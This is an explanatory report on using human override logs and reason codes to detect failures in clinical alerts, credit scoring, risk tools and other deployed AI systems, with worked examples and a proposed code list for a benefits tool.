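# Using Human Override Records and Reason Codes to Find Failures in Deployed AI Systems

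## What an override record is and what it can show

Many AI systems advise a person instead of acting alone. A hospital program warns about a prescription, a bank's model scores a loan application, or a risk tool sorts people on probation by risk, and someone then decides whether to follow the advice. When that person decides differently, the software can record the disagreement, often with a reason. Organisations have studied these records for decades to find out where a system goes wrong in daily use. The main difficulty is that a disagreement doesn't show whether the person or the system was wrong.

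Health record software at Partners Healthcare, a hospital group in Boston, displayed an alert when a patient taking digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium test in the past 90 days. Digoxin is a heart drug that is more dangerous when blood potassium is low. One clinician overrode the alert and typed "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) studied more than 36,000 such comments in *Cranky comments*. For each alert, they extracted a record containing the rule's identification number and description, the date, and any comment from the clinician.

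Those four items indicate a problem but not its cause, which the researchers found by reviewing patients' charts and the rule's logic. Laboratories sometimes enter a word instead of a number in the potassium field, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood cells in the sample had burst. Any such word set off the alert, even for patients with no reading below 3.0. After hospital staff corrected the rule, it fired 474 times a week instead of 977. Aaron and colleagues examined all 120 rules with at least ten comments and found faults in 75 of them, more than a quarter of the 282 rules in use. The total may be higher, because they did not investigate rules with fewer comments.

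An override is a reviewer's decision to reject, reverse or change an AI output. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can override it, such as a clinician, judge, caseworker, loan officer or programmer. Acceptance means following the output unchanged, whether or not the reviewer examined it. The Boston clinician explained the override in free text, but other systems ask for a reason code, which is a category from a fixed list. The purpose of collecting these records is to find failure modes, which are repeatable ways a system goes wrong, with a recognisable cause or circumstance. Text in the potassium field is a failure mode, and one clinician's irritation with one alert is at most a clue to it.

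*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm, as a radiologist might correct an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, someone watches many cases and then retrains or redesigns the system. An override is an act of real-time oversight, and its record provides data for systemic oversight.

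Rejecting an output and modifying it are both overrides, but they provide different information. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for training clinical AI on clinicians' overrides, lets the clinician accept, modify or reject a recommendation. A doctor who prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose has agreed with most of the recommendation and shown that the dose is the part to question. A doctor who refuses the drug may object to the diagnosis, the drug, the dose or the timing. A log with a single yes-or-no field for "overridden" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

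The simplest statistic is the override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs that reviewers saw and could have overridden. Even this depends on what counts as an override. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) examined 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The software logged 200 of them as overridden. But physicians often withdrew an order after an alert, then entered it again within 48 hours. After reading the medical records and counting those cases too, the researchers found 355 overrides.

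### The four possible cases

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or overrides it. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 800 are wrong, and reviewers override 400 of the wrong outputs and 368 of the 9,200 correct ones.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI output wrong | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| AI output correct | 368 | 8,832 | 9,200 |
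| Total | 768 | 9,232 | 10,000 |

The override rate is 7.7%. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, is 50%. The false override rate, the share of correct outputs that they override, is 4%. Correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that reviewers override nearly as many correct outputs as wrong ones. The AI was therefore wrong in only 52% of the overrides. Another 400 wrong outputs are missed errors, which are among the 9,232 acceptances.

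An organisation that keeps an override log sees only the bottom row. If its managers took every override for an AI error, they would count 768 errors, close to the true 800. But 368 of those overridden outputs were correct, and the count would miss half of the real errors. A much better system could also produce the same bottom row. If only 200 outputs were wrong, and reviewers overrode 190 of those along with 578 correct ones, the override rate would again be 7.7%.

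How useful override records are for finding AI failures depends on how many overrides point to a real AI error and how many errors lead to no override.

The reasons reviewers give for overrides often don't show whether the AI was wrong, because many of them aren't about the AI. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment in patients with kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times, choosing a reason from a short list. In 650 of those overrides, the reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The alert may have been right in all of these cases. Eleven clinicians chose "will order different dose", which is a modification of the recommendation. The list had no option for saying that the alert was wrong, though some clinicians said so in free-text comments.

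An override can also come from the reviewer's own limits. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical nurse practitioner who gets a sound recommendation to start a heart failure drug but refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, having never started a patient on the drug alone. If enough other practitioners do the same, a system that learns from overrides will stop recommending a drug that patients need.

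Acceptances are even harder to interpret than overrides. In the same example, another clinician accepts the recommendation, but she accepts 95% of what the system proposes, so her agreement is almost worthless as evidence. Some acceptances reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and a reviewer cannot distinguish these from considered agreement using the log alone.

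Park and colleagues filled in a table of this kind with real cases by having a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge both the alert and the response. They found 340 justified overrides of irrelevant alerts and 15 overrides of alerts that the physician should have heeded. In 13 cases the alert was relevant and the response appropriate. In 8 the alert was irrelevant and the response inappropriate, which is the nearest equivalent to a missed error, and in 6 the panel could not judge the response. The alert was therefore at fault in 96% of overrides, compared with 52% in the invented example. The difference is mostly because only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant, in a sample that the researchers deliberately drew from frequently overridden alerts. The judgments are also not very reliable, since the panel's agreement on whether the physician had responded appropriately had a kappa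 of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two questions also pull against each other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, written *d′*, from the reviewer's reluctance to override, written *c*. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false override rate, the standard formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets them out, are

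$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example *H* is 0.50 and *F* is 0.04, so *d′* is 1.75 and *c* is 0.88. A positive *c* means that reviewers lean towards accepting. Now suppose that managers urge them to be more suspicious, and *c* falls to zero while their ability stays the same. They catch about 650 of the 800 errors instead of 400. They also override about 1,750 correct outputs, and the share of overrides that point to a real error drops from 52% to 27%. Anyone who scores reviewers on caught errors alone will push them in this direction.

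### Where the practice comes from

Banks were among the first to keep such records systematically. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency instructed the US national banks it supervises to review tracking reports on their scoring models, "including the performance of overrides". The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, defined the main terms in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who scored above it. The manual also sorts overrides by the reason for them. Informational overrides rest on facts that the score did not include, policy overrides on a special rule, and intuitional overrides on someone's judgement. Only the informational type points directly to something missing from the model. According to the FDIC,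 frequent overrides of any type leave a bank unable to measure how well its scoring system works.

Courts and probation services also adopted risk scores that staff can override. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, studied a US system in which probation officers may depart from a person's risk classification for certain policy reasons, such as a sex offence or persistent violence. In New York City, judges receive release recommendations and can ignore them. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* found that judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release someone who had prior convictions or warrants. The assessment had already counted criminal history, so judges who override it for that reason may be counting the same fact twice.

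Self-driving tests show why raw override counts can mislead. From 2014, California required companies to report disengagements every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition, which covers both a deactivation after the technology fails and a test driver's takeover for safety. The reports described the circumstances of each event, but the California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) against using them to compare companies. The DMV dropped the reports in April 2026. Commenters had complained that companies were over-reporting routine deactivations with no bearing on safety, and the DMV agreed in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Companies now report more narrowly defined events, including system failures, hard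 braking and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes.

The largest body of research on overrides concerns hospital medication alerts. Many of these alerts interrupt the prescriber, who must click a button or give a reason to continue, so overrides are recorded in the course of normal work. A pharmacist or physician can later use the patient's chart to check whether the alert or the prescriber was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that expert reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. These ranges are so wide that a typical figure for medication alerts means little and would be a poor guide to a different kind of system.

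### From written rules to learned models

Most of these alerts follow rules that a person wrote, but many newer systems are learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data. The four cases and the two questions apply to both, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how a system produces its output. Reviewers' motives probably carry over too, since a clinician can be rushed when reviewing either kind.

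The meaning of "wrong" carries over less well to learned models. Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if it had fired at least once against its own stated logic, and anyone can check whether 4.3 is below 3.0. A learned model has no stated logic to violate. If it gives a borrower a 30% chance of default and the borrower repays, the repayment does not show that the 30% was wrong. Before anyone can fill in the top two rows of the table, someone has to decide what counts as an error, using later outcomes or independent experts.

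Learned models can also be harder to repair. The potassium fault was in one condition of one rule, and staff could rewrite it. The fault behind a cluster of overrides of a learned model may have no single location, and retraining to fix it can change outputs elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues add that AI systems are opaque and probabilistic and that their performance can drift over time, so last year's overrides may describe a model that now behaves differently. A change in laboratory or drug codes can also break a written rule overnight, but staff can still read the rule.

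The base rate of errors may be the most important difference. In Seoul nearly every alert was irrelevant, so nearly every override was justified. Most outputs of a good learned model are correct. If the reviewers in the invented example still override 50% of wrong outputs and 4% of correct ones, but the model improves until only 100 of its 10,000 outputs are wrong, they will override 50 wrong outputs and 396 correct ones. Only 11% of overrides will then point to a real error.

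## What to record at each decision, and which reason codes to offer

If only one override in nine points to a real AI error, as in the last example, investigators need the software to record more than a date and a click for each case so they can find that one.

In an invented example, a council uses a tool that reads applications for help with rent and recommends approving or refusing each one. A caseworker makes the decision. The tool recommends refusing one claim because the applicant's recorded income is £2,400 a month, above the £2,000 limit. The caseworker has a letter showing that the applicant's job has ended, and approves the claim. An analysable record of that decision would have ten fields, besides a case number and a date.

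| Field | Entry for this claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2, with April's eligibility rules | Did the problem begin with an update? |
| Inputs as they stood | Income £2,400, from payroll data two months old | Did the tool have the right facts? |
| Output and confidence | Refuse, 91% | What did the tool recommend, and how firmly? |
| What the reviewer saw | The income total, without the date of the data | Could the reviewer have spotted an error? |
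| Reviewer's role | Caseworker, under a coded identity | Do the overrides come from one team or person? |
| Time taken | Four minutes | Was there time to examine the case? |
| Action | Rejected the output | Did the reviewer accept, modify, reject or postpone? |
| Alternative chosen | Approved at £310 a month | How far was the decision from the output? |
| Reason | A recorded fact is wrong | Where should an investigator look first? |
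| Later outcome | No appeal or repayment demand after a year | Is there later evidence about who was right? |

The record must include a copy of the inputs as they were at the moment of decision. If the payroll data is updated a week later, an analyst who opens the live file will see an applicant with no income and a tool that recommended refusal, and will probably blame the model for a fault in the data. Staff can also change the inputs themselves. The caseworker could have typed an income of zero, run the tool again and accepted the new recommendation. The log would then show an acceptance and no override. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rules on credit ratings require banks to monitor cases in which staff overrode a model's rating, excluded variables or altered inputs.

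The log should record what the reviewer saw, because this is hard to reconstruct later. For *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected the reasons that clinicians at ten US health organisations gave for overriding warnings about drug combinations. The researchers could not tell how many reasons had fitted on the screen or whether clinicians had to scroll, because the organisations did not consistently record changes to the display. The log should also show whether the output appeared at all. In the trial of the kidney disease alert, the software triggered alerts for doctors in the comparison group without displaying them. If the log does not record whether an output was displayed, an analyst could count outputs that nobody saw as accepted.

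The model version is worth recording partly because staff may react to the change of model itself. The FDIC expects that override rates may rise when a bank moves to a new scoring system, until staff gain confidence in it. An analyst who knows the date of the switch can consider that explanation before looking for a fault in the new model.

A click on "accept" or "override" may not be the reviewer's final decision. In the kidney disease trial, a doctor who clicked "accept" sent the recommended orders to a shopping cart but still had to sign them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors signed only about a third of these orders. Other doctors dismissed the alert and ordered the recommended treatment by another route. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed an order by mistake, and one patient wrote in to ask about a drug she had never taken. Software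 therefore needs to link each response to what the reviewer did next in the same case. Singh and colleagues make this a design requirement because a rejection alone doesn't show what the clinician wanted instead.

Postponing an alert is a separate action from accepting or overriding it. Doctors in the same trial chose "remind me next visit" for 182 of the 1,243 alerts, and the software did not ask them why. Some may have valued the advice but run out of time, while others may have postponed to get past the alert quickly without giving a reason. Counting postponements as acceptances or overrides would distort the counts.

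### Acceptances need a record too

You can't tell from a log of overrides alone whether caseworkers override the tool more often for one group of applicants than for others. Suppose 60 of the council's last 100 overrides concerned self-employed applicants. If 60% of all applicants are self-employed, caseworkers override the tool at the same rate for them as for everyone else. If only 10% are, caseworkers override it more than thirteen times as often for self-employed applicants as for everyone else.

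Banks need the full set of decisions for the same reason. Under the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of its credit card manual, a bank divides its high-side overrides (refusals) by the number of applicants above the cut-off, and its low-side overrides (approvals) by the number below it. A lender also needs records of ordinary approvals to judge whether its overrides were sensible. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, suggests as a rule of thumb that customers approved by a low-side override should repay at least as well as those who scored just above the cut-off.

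Fairness is another reason to record the decisions in which the lender followed the score. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) warned that lenders may discriminate unlawfully if they override the score for some applicants but not for others in a similar position. One contributor, Dan Immergluck, cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender found to have favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. Detecting such a pattern requires comparing the favoured applicants' files with those of similar applicants for whom the lender followed the score.

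When a caseworker accepts a recommendation, the record needs every field except the reason. Asking caseworkers to justify each acceptance would double their form-filling and produce little useful information, since most would write that the recommendation looked right.

### What the record costs in privacy and trust

The ten fields add up to a detailed file on the applicant and another on the caseworker. Free text adds to the privacy risk. Wright and colleagues left out free-text reasons because their earlier work had found patients' health information in them, and sometimes passwords. Several of the ten organisations would share only totals with no patient details. That protected patients, but it kept the researchers from seeing which drugs had caused the overrides, which someone repairing the alerts would most want to know.

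A council can reduce this conflict by keeping the saved inputs in its case system, under the usual access controls. Analysts can work from a separate table of codes, versions and broad case types, and request individual files when a pattern justifies it. The saved inputs should also have a deletion date, late enough for appeals and other outcomes to arrive.

The harm to staff is harder to prevent through design. Singh and colleagues propose a system that gives every clinician a skill score between 0 and 1 in each clinical area, updates it weekly, and shows supervisors who has gaps. FICO recommends reason codes for evaluating an underwriter's decisions. A manager who wants faster work would be equally tempted to judge staff by the time field. Once reviewers know that managers use the log to judge them, they have a motive to choose the code that makes them look best, or to accept a doubtful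 output to avoid the form.

Each record should include a coded identity for the reviewer. Without one, 50 overrides by one caseworker would look like 50 people independently finding the same fault. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management should hold the key to the codes, and staff should know in advance what managers may use the records for. The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that the EU's AI Act includes a duty to retain automatic logs, so some logging will happen regardless.

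### What makes a code informative

A useful reason code separates overrides that look the same but have different causes and need different follow-up. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes two types of alert that prescribers and pharmacists overrode more than 90% of the time. One warned about two blood thinners prescribed within 14 days of each other, and staff overrode it because the patient was not taking both at once. The other warned about pairs of drugs that can lengthen the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity. Staff overrode it when the patient's interval was normal or they had already arranged a follow-up heart tracing.

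The two alerts had similar override rates but needed different fixes. The blood thinner alert needed a time window suited to that pair of drugs, and the heart alert needed access to the patient's latest QT measurement. If both groups of staff had chosen "alert not useful", the codes would have added no information beyond the override rate.

"Will monitor", a common choice on medication alerts, has the same weakness as the plans on the kidney disease list. A prescriber might choose it because the alert is right but the risk is worth taking, or because the alert overstates the risk and a routine blood test is enough to manage it.

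Codes are also unhelpful when they repeat information the software already has. For example, "Will order different dose" only duplicates the prescription. A better code would give the reason the recommended dose was unsuitable.

### Five sources of disagreement

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types by where the disagreement comes from, and assign each type to a different part of the system. They want to train a model on overrides, which has its own dangers, but the same types are also useful for finding faults. Three of the five resemble the FDIC's categories for lenders.

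| Type | Why the clinician departs from the output | What to update | Nearest FDIC type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The information the system receives | Informational |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The model that ranks the treatments | Intuitional |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Neither model; drop the case from the training data | None |
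| Protocol | Must follow an institution's rule | The system's description of local rules | Policy |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | The estimate of the clinician's skill, perhaps with added support | None |

If a doctor rejects a recommendation because the patient says she has stopped taking her tablets, that is a context override. If the doctor agrees with the advice but has no time to counsel her until next week, it is a workflow override. If the clinic requires a cardiologist's approval before anyone starts the drug, it is a protocol override. A log could record all three as "recommendation rejected", but only the first is a reason to give the system more information about the patient.

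Singh and colleagues propose to infer these types from four kinds of evidence, since they don't expect clinicians to label the types themselves, least of all capability. The system would look at what the clinician chose instead, the clinician's past overrides, whether highly skilled colleagues accept the same recommendation, and any reason the clinician gave. For example, a clinician who changes the drug but stays within its class probably has a context or judgment reason, while one who replaces the whole plan with a referral probably has a protocol or capability reason. These clues often conflict, so the result would be a set of probabilities, such as 60% capability and 30% context.

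This inference is plausible but unproven. The estimates of type and skill depend on each other, and Singh and colleagues have not shown that the calculation settles on a stable answer. The clues can also mislead, because a heart specialist who keeps rejecting a flawed heart failure recommendation leaves much the same record as a novice who avoids heart failure drugs. A stated reason is also imperfect evidence, but it is worth asking for because it can distinguish these two people when their histories look alike.

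The scheme needs two changes before it suits a search for AI failures. First, it needs a separate code for wrong facts, because the context code covers only facts the system never received, and the two problems need different repairs. The council would fix a missing fact by adding a question to its form, and a stale income figure by repairing the payroll feed. Second, workflow overrides should stay in the analysis, even if they are noise for training. A tool that keeps recommending home visits nobody is free to make is failing in use, although each recommendation may be sound.

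### Reasons that hospitals and lenders offer

Existing lists rarely make these distinctions. The ten organisations that Wright and colleagues studied offered 177 different reasons for overriding a drug interaction alert, with between 3 and 100 at each. The researchers sorted the reasons into 12 categories by grouping similar ones together. Three categories accounted for 78% of the reasons that clinicians gave in 2016:

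| Category | Times chosen | Organisations offering it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 795,990 | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 411,782 | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 365,734 | 9 |
| Error in data | 2,841 | 2 |

These totals reflect the lists of codes as much as the alerts. One organisation, which required a reason for every override and offered 16 codes, supplied two-thirds of the 2 million reasons. "Error in data" makes up about 0.1% of the total, but eight organisations had no such code, so the figure doesn't show that data errors were rare. "Not clinically significant" includes both "inaccurate warning" and "low risk", though someone repairing the alerts would treat a false warning differently from a true warning about a trivial danger.

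Half of the 177 override reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Clinicians could explain an override by choosing "patient is NOT pregnant" or "patient does not have stated allergy", because many organisations used one list for every kind of medication alert. Some organisations said their software allowed only one list, and others had never set up separate ones. In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the reasons differ by type of alert. "Patient tolerated before" is common for allergy alerts, and "will adjust the dose as recommended" is common for dose alerts.

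Clinicians chose another of the 12 categories 11,969 times when they overrode an alert they agreed with. They intended to stop the other drug, but some systems didn't let them do so from the alert, so they had to override it and remember to cancel the drug afterwards. Adding a button to the alert for cancelling the other drug would fix this.

The lists are muddled partly because they serve several purposes. According to Wright and colleagues, organisations collect reasons to document the prescriber's thinking in case of a malpractice claim, to inform the pharmacist, to make prescribers think twice, and to improve the alerts. "Benefit outweighs risk" is useful to have on file if a patient sues, but it is almost no help to the people who maintain the alert.

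Lenders' codes are closer to a diagnosis. An informational override, for example, might rest on a history of paying rent on time. Immergluck pointed out that scoring systems could leave out this history, to the disadvantage of minority borrowers. But the categories can be hard to apply. *What is a compensating factor*, a help page for Marquis' lending software, gives the example of a borrower with poor credit whom a bank approves because of a longstanding relationship. The reason could be information missing from the score, a bank policy on loyal customers, or a loan officer's hunch. An analyst would test the first by checking whether long-term customers repay more reliably than their scores predict, while the second needs only a written rule.

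US regulators now give banks less direction on overrides. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 credit scoring guidance that had told banks to review them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the replacement, which encourages user feedback in general terms but sets no enforceable standards. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that gives its loan officers a language model has to design its own reason codes.

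### A worked list for a benefits tool

The council could offer its caseworkers eleven codes. The letter in each code shows the type of reason: a fault in the input (I) or output (O), sound advice that staff cannot act on (A), a conflict with policy (P), or a reviewer's uncertainty (U).

| Reason code | Example | Suspected failure mode | First follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1. A recorded fact is wrong | Payroll data lists a job that has ended | Stale or misread data | Compare the saved input with the original document |
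| I2. A relevant fact is missing | A grandchild has moved in | No question on the form, or a failed data transfer | Check whether the applicant had a chance to report it |
| O1. The output breaks a rule the tool should apply | The tool counts an exempt disability payment as income | Rule coded or learned wrongly | Run test claims that involve the rule |
| O2. The evidence cited does not support the output | The tool cites a payment that is not on the bank statement | Misread or invented evidence | Check other claims with the same type of document |
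| O3. The facts are right but the conclusion is unreasonable | The tool treats a birthday gift as regular wages | Poor weighing of unusual evidence | Ask a second caseworker to decide without seeing the first decision |
| A1. Right, but no time, staff or service | No officer is free for a recommended home visit | Advice ignores capacity | Compare recommendations with available appointments |
| A2. Right, but wrong person or moment | The advice arrives before the interview | Faulty routing or timing | Check when the tool sends its advice, and to whom |
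| P1. A policy outside the tool decides the case | An emergency rule covers people fleeing violence | Scope of the tool too wide | Confirm the policy, then add it or exclude such claims |
| U1. Too little on the screen to judge | Income figures have no dates | Display omits necessary evidence | Review the saved screen and get a second decision |
| U2. Outside my experience | The applicant has a trust fund | None yet | Refer to a specialist, who records a separate decision |
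| X. Other | Free text | Unknown | Read every month |

The codes need definitions that let a new caseworker tell them apart. O1 covers rules the tool is meant to follow, and P1 covers rules nobody gave it. A wrong eligibility limit inside the tool is therefore O1, even though a caseworker might call it a policy problem. O2 matters most for tools built on language models, which can cite a document for something it doesn't contain. HUD's *Post Endorsement Loan Review Codes* (2017), a US housing department list for reviewing approved mortgages, has a similar code, AU01, for automated approvals that the documents on file do not support.

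Of the output codes, O3 is the weakest evidence of a fault in the model. The caseworker disagrees with the output but can't point to a broken rule or false citation, so the follow-up is to get a second opinion before looking for a fault. The U codes are even weaker evidence, but without them an unsure caseworker would have to report a fault in the tool or the data that they hadn't seen.

Every code records a suspicion, and an investigator may reach a different conclusion. In the opening example, the caseworker would choose I1. Suppose the investigator corrects the income, runs the same model version again, and still gets a recommendation to refuse. In that case, the stale figure was only part of the problem. The investigator's finding belongs in a separate field, because if it replaced the caseworker's code, nobody could later measure how often I1 turns out to be right.

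### Short lists, several reasons and "other"

A long list of reason codes can separate more causes, but only if reviewers read it. Wright and colleagues recommend a small number of reasons written for the specific alert, and they suspect that reviewers who face a long list pick almost at random. Their data support this suspicion but don't prove it. At three organisations, giving a reason was optional. Clinicians gave one for 12% of overrides at the organisation with 100 codes. The other two had only three codes each, and clinicians gave one for 82% of overrides at the first but 8% at the second, so a short list evidently doesn't ensure that clinicians give a reason.

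The number of choices on the screen at once matters more than the total number of codes. Singh and colleagues want a response in one or two clicks, and consider even ten seconds of form-filling intolerable for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. The council could first show six options (input, output, cannot act, policy, unsure and other), then the two or three codes under the chosen heading. Software can also hide codes that cannot apply, such as A1 when the recommendation requires no visit or service.

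An override can have more than one reason, as when an applicant's income is out of date and an emergency rule also applies. Marquis's software accepts up to three reasons per record. With eleven codes, that allows 231 combinations, most of which would contain too few cases to study. Analysts can still count each code separately, but the shares will add up to more than 100%. A practical compromise is to record one main reason, which the instructions define as the one that would have changed the decision by itself, and an optional second reason. Analysts can then count each override once by its main reason and use the second reasons to see which problems occur together.

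An "other" code is useful only if people explain why they chose it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers chose "other" for 98 of them and typed an explanation for only 18 of those 98. Vague codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous" can also leave the reason for an override unrecorded, and FICO advises lenders to get rid of them.

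But removing "other" would hide any reasons the designers didn't foresee. The doctors in the kidney disease trial typed 98 comments, including some that gave reasons missing from the official list. One wrote "Does not have CKD", disputing the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease on which the alert depended. Another wrote "Angioedema to ACE!", reporting a dangerous swelling caused by the recommended type of drug. "Not PCP" meant that the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care physician, and "Never met him yet" meant that it had come too early in the visit. On the council's list, the first comment would be I1, the second I2, and the last two A2.

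The list should therefore keep "other", with a text box and a person who reads the answers. An explanation that keeps recurring should become a code. In the primary care study, six of the 18 explanations were that another health professional had recommended the drug, which is frequent enough to consider adding as a code. A large share of "other" responses suggests that the list needs work, and the text answers are the first place to look for what to change.

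### Changing the list without breaking the series

Reason-code lists have to change as tools and policies do, and each change can create a false trend. The FDIC tells its examiners to check whether the way a bank drops or re-codes exceptions undermines its tracking. Banks often keep the code on a loan after the condition that triggered it has gone, so they can still compare those loans with ordinary ones.

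HUD's list has a definition, a start date and a retired date for every code, which makes revisions simple to manage. Under this model, the council would revise a code by retiring it and creating another with a new identifier. It would never delete a code or give an old one a new meaning. Each override record should also include the version of the list and the order in which the codes appeared, since people may choose a code more often when it is at the top.

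Splitting a code is safer than redrawing several at once. Suppose the council began with a single code for "facts wrong or missing", and caseworkers chose it 100 times a month and "other" 60 times. After the council splits the code into I1 and I2, caseworkers choose I1 70 times, I2 45 times and "other" 45 times. The sum of I1 and I2 continues the old series, so the council can compare the new total of 115 with the earlier 100. "Other" fell by the same 15, so the increase probably comes from caseworkers using the more clearly worded codes for cases they used to put under "other".

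The council can check this by having two people assign the new codes to a few hundred overrides from before the change, using the saved inputs and comments. If they move about a quarter of the old "other" cases into I1 and I2, the rise came from the change to the code list. The comparison is much harder if a new model version arrived in the same month, so the council should make the two changes at different times.

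## Getting reviewers to give true reasons

Even a well-worded list of codes is useful only if reviewers choose from it with some care. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, 95% of which physicians overrode. Each time, the software made them choose from a drop-down menu and then offered a text box.

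| Reason recorded | Overrides | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Other menu choices | 102,244 | 2.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The menu included "No overridden reason selected", so physicians could complete the required field without giving a reason. The most common answer, "physician approved override", only repeats that an override took place. Meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh" made up 68% of the free-text entries. Only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment.

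These alerts had faults that physicians could have reported. A physician who wanted to give nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, might combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could then issue several duplicate-drug alerts. It also compared new prescriptions with drugs the patient no longer took. Duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of the total, yet the menu had no option for saying the drugs weren't duplicates.

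The codes were no better at revealing dangerous overrides, because "Physician approved override" could describe a sound decision or a dangerous one equally well. Two pharmacists checked 307 overrides against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate, but of the 37 overrides of "new drug allergy" alerts, they judged only 16 appropriate.

### Plans offered as reasons

Most of the answers to the kidney disease alert were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* infers that the doctors understood the advice and had good clinical reasons to wait. That may be right, but a doctor who only wanted to close the alert would have chosen from the same list. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, so a plan may also have been the most honest answer available.

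Researchers can check whether reviewers carry out such plans. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared prescribers' stated reasons with patients' charts, but only for overrides the researchers had already judged appropriate. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of these cases but ordered the necessary test in time in only 43. They had promised to adjust the dose in 35 cases and did so in 21.

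Claims about the past did better when checked. Prescribers said 78 times that the patient had already tolerated the two drugs together, and in 63 of those cases the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for the claim to be plausible. This test is lenient because it checks how long the patient had been on the drug, not whether the patient felt well.

The researchers drew their sample from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so other prescribers may keep more of their promises. A missing test also doesn't prove that a promise was insincere, since the prescriber may have forgotten or the patient may not have come back. But anyone analysing the codes should treat "will monitor" as an intention. If a list must include plans, the software should check whether the promised action happened and record the result. For example, when a caseworker overrides a refusal and promises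 to request a payslip, the council could check two weeks later whether the request went out.

### Why reviewers give poor reasons

Reviewers use catch-all options for answers that belong under a more specific code. In the primary care study, prescribers chose "other" 80 times without explaining why. The charts suggested a possible reason in 70 of those cases, and in 47 the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. Many of these prescribers could probably have chosen "Patient has already tolerated combination", which was on the list.

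Caseworkers are also more likely to choose the first option on a list, because it is the quickest to reach. The council can measure this effect by showing the codes in reverse order to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers. If 40% of overrides get code I1 (a recorded fact is wrong) when it is at the top and 28% when it is at the bottom, the 12-point difference comes from its position. Each caseworker should keep the same order throughout, since people who use a menu every day learn where things are.

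Time pressure makes compulsory fields less informative. Inpatient physicians in Riyadh received 323 alerts for every 100 medications they ordered. At that rate, physicians will fill in a compulsory text box, but they may type only a single letter, such as the "x" that one doctor entered in the kidney disease trial.

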